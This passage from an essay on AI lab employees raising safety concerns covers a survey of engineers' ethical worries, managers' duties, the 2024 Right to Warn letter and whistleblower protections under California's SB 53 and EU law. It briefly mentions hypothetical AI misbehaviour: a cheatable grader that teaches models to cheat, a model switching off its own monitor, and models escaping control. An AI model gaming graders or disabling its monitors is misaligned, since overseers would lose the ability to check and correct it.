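The defence works for readers who are already convinced, but Ruth isn't. She would first need a reason to think her work does more harm than good, and describing it in new words doesn't give her one. The professors also suggested asking a chatbot every month for a list of the company's morally questionable behaviour. That could turn up things Ruth ought to know, but to judge the company fairly she would have to ask about its good behaviour as well.

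A few comments are weak evidence of what persuades people. Some readers also disliked the post because much of it appeared to be AI-written, so it's hard to tell how much of the annoyance came from the wording.

### Having a concern and being able to act on it

The six questions assume that researchers who notice a problem can do something about it. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) found in *It's about power* that software engineers often can't. They surveyed 115 people in 2022 about ethical concerns with software the respondents had been asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. The most common concerns were military use (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Three people worried about putting others out of work, and human extinction isn't among the concerns listed.

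An engineer's success in raising a concern depended largely on how much of the business it called into question. One interviewee found a safety problem in software that simulated construction cranes, and the company investigated eagerly because several cranes had recently been in serious accidents. Another worked for a payday lender and objected to payday lending. "It's not really a concern you can raise," he said, because he would have been asking the founders to close the company.

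Between these extremes, tactics and bargaining power mattered. A researcher who feared that a face-recognition project would lead to surveillance steered it towards a less worrying use by telling managers that the original plan needed more staff than they had. An engineer on hospital software refused to put patients at risk with a rushed update and told his manager to discipline or fire him, and the managers reconsidered. But when another engineer proposed a way to stop a rounding error from denying people insurance, the client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and the engineer quit.

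Engineers found it easier to act on their concerns if they had savings, and harder if they had dependants or work visas. Many described anxiety, depression or isolation. One was so distressed by what his employer wanted that he threw up in the car park before work. Another felt much more grounded after finding colleagues with the same worries. Ruth could offer Nadia that kind of support even if they never agree.

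These engineers chose to answer a survey about ethical concerns, so the study can't show how common such concerns are. A 2024 survey of 421 developers is somewhat better evidence of that. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that over half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, though such regret is very different from fear of a catastrophe.

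The comparison with AI laboratories is imperfect. Only one of the people Widder and colleagues interviewed was working for a large technology company at the time. Leading AI researchers also have more bargaining power than most programmers, and the laboratories' chief executives often say in public that they share the fear. But the pattern probably holds at the laboratories too. A cheatable grader is like the fault in the crane software, so Anton can expect his employer to want it fixed. Nadia's complaint that the laboratory is moving too fast is closer to objecting to payday loans at a payday lender. The laboratory will usually be more willing to act if she reports a particular fault, though the fault may matter less than the pace.

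### What a manager owes a worried employee

If Nadia takes her complaint to her manager, he should restate it until she agrees that he has understood it, and should ask early on whether she is reporting a specific danger. He can't assume that the rest of the team is content just because nobody else has complained. In a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, Connor Leahy, who works for a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, said that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist.

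The manager also owes her a reasoned answer by an agreed date, preferably in writing. The answer can be no, but it should give her something to check, such as "we think the tests you want would take six weeks and find little, because of these results," rather than an assurance like "we take safety very seriously." If the evidence is confidential, the manager can at least tell her who outside the project has seen it.

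Protection from retaliation has to cover dull assignments and bad references as well as dismissal. An employee on a work visa may also hear a threat in a remark that a colleague would ignore. Having a friendly manager isn't enough protection either. Some engineers in the 2022 survey found it easier to speak up when executives kept an open door, but others found it harder because they liked the boss.

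Finally, Nadia needs a way to escalate her complaint without going through her manager, who may lose a bonus if the release slips. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the release should be able to hear her complaint and delay the release if she is right.

Leila's manager can do less about a laboratory's training runs, but he can pass on a concern as a paying customer and tell Leila what the laboratory said.

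### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that companies know far more about the dangers than outsiders do, and that ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much because they focus on illegal acts, while many AI risks aren't yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

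1. A company will not forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by withholding money that an employee has already earned, such as vested shares.
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
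4. It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle requires the most of companies. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. William Saunders, who signed the letter after leaving OpenAI, distinguishes confidential information from trade secrets in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Confidential information is anything that isn't public, including internal discussions, while a trade secret would help a rival copy the system. So a model's failure on a safety test could be confidential without being a trade secret.

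Without the fourth principle, a company that ignored a warning could also punish anyone who revealed that it had. A company can object that this principle lets employees decide for themselves when the other processes have failed. If it feared leaks, it might tell its staff less, which would make them worse at spotting danger. An independent organisation that both sides trusted would remove much of this difficulty, so the second principle is the most important.

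*Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers* (Verma and Tiku) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Debate is much easier to promise than any of the letter's four principles. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously.

### Whistleblower law in California

California has since enacted part of what the signatories wanted. Its general whistleblower law already protected employees in any industry who reported illegal conduct, but not those who reported a danger that broke no law. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, extends protection to some reports of such dangers at companies that train the largest AI models.

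Under the new section of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces as of 1 January 2026, these companies may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. She can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Journalists aren't on the list, so she has less freedom than the signatories asked for.

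Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as the threat of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

Nadia is probably a covered employee, meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but Ruth may not be. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition quite narrow. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, says that the definition probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way, but that a court may have to decide.

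Even if Ruth isn't covered, the law protects her when she reports a violation of SB 53 to the authorities. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Larger companies are also barred from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Ruth could therefore safely tell the Attorney General that her laboratory had lied about a test. She would have less protection if she reported a dangerous model that the laboratory had described truthfully.

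Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation. The company's officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except that an officer or director accused in a report does not see that report or the response to it.

If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway, which gives her a real advantage. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 per violation. LawAI thinks this won't deter a company of this size, though damages from a lawsuit might. Contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour, generally get no protection.

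Nadia's complaint at lunch would hardly qualify for legal protection. An extra one-in-two-million chance of catastrophe from a colleague's project isn't a specific and substantial danger, and speeding up AI is legal. A report that a model had switched off its own monitor would have a much better chance of qualifying. People who think the whole industry is moving too fast mostly have to rely on their employer's tolerance.

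### Whistleblower law in the EU

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more people than SB 53. It protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants. It also protects family members, whom SB 53 doesn't cover, according to LawAI. That matters in an industry where couples often work for competing or related companies. A whistleblower can go straight to a public authority. She can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she has good reason to think the danger to the public is imminent.

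The EU's AI Act extends the EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. As in California's general whistleblower law, the protection depends on a breach, so a danger that breaks no rule may fall outside it. But the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignores one may be breaking the law. Each member state implements the directive through its own law, so an employee should get local legal advice before reporting anything.

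Anton's and Leila's employers don't train frontier models, so if the two work in California, only the general law covers them. It protects Anton if he reports a crime, but not if he reports a lawful grader that teaches models to cheat. Owen has no employer who could retaliate against him. He is more likely to receive a warning than to give one, so he should publish an address where users can report that his agent has done something dangerous, and ask someone else to read the messages when he is away.
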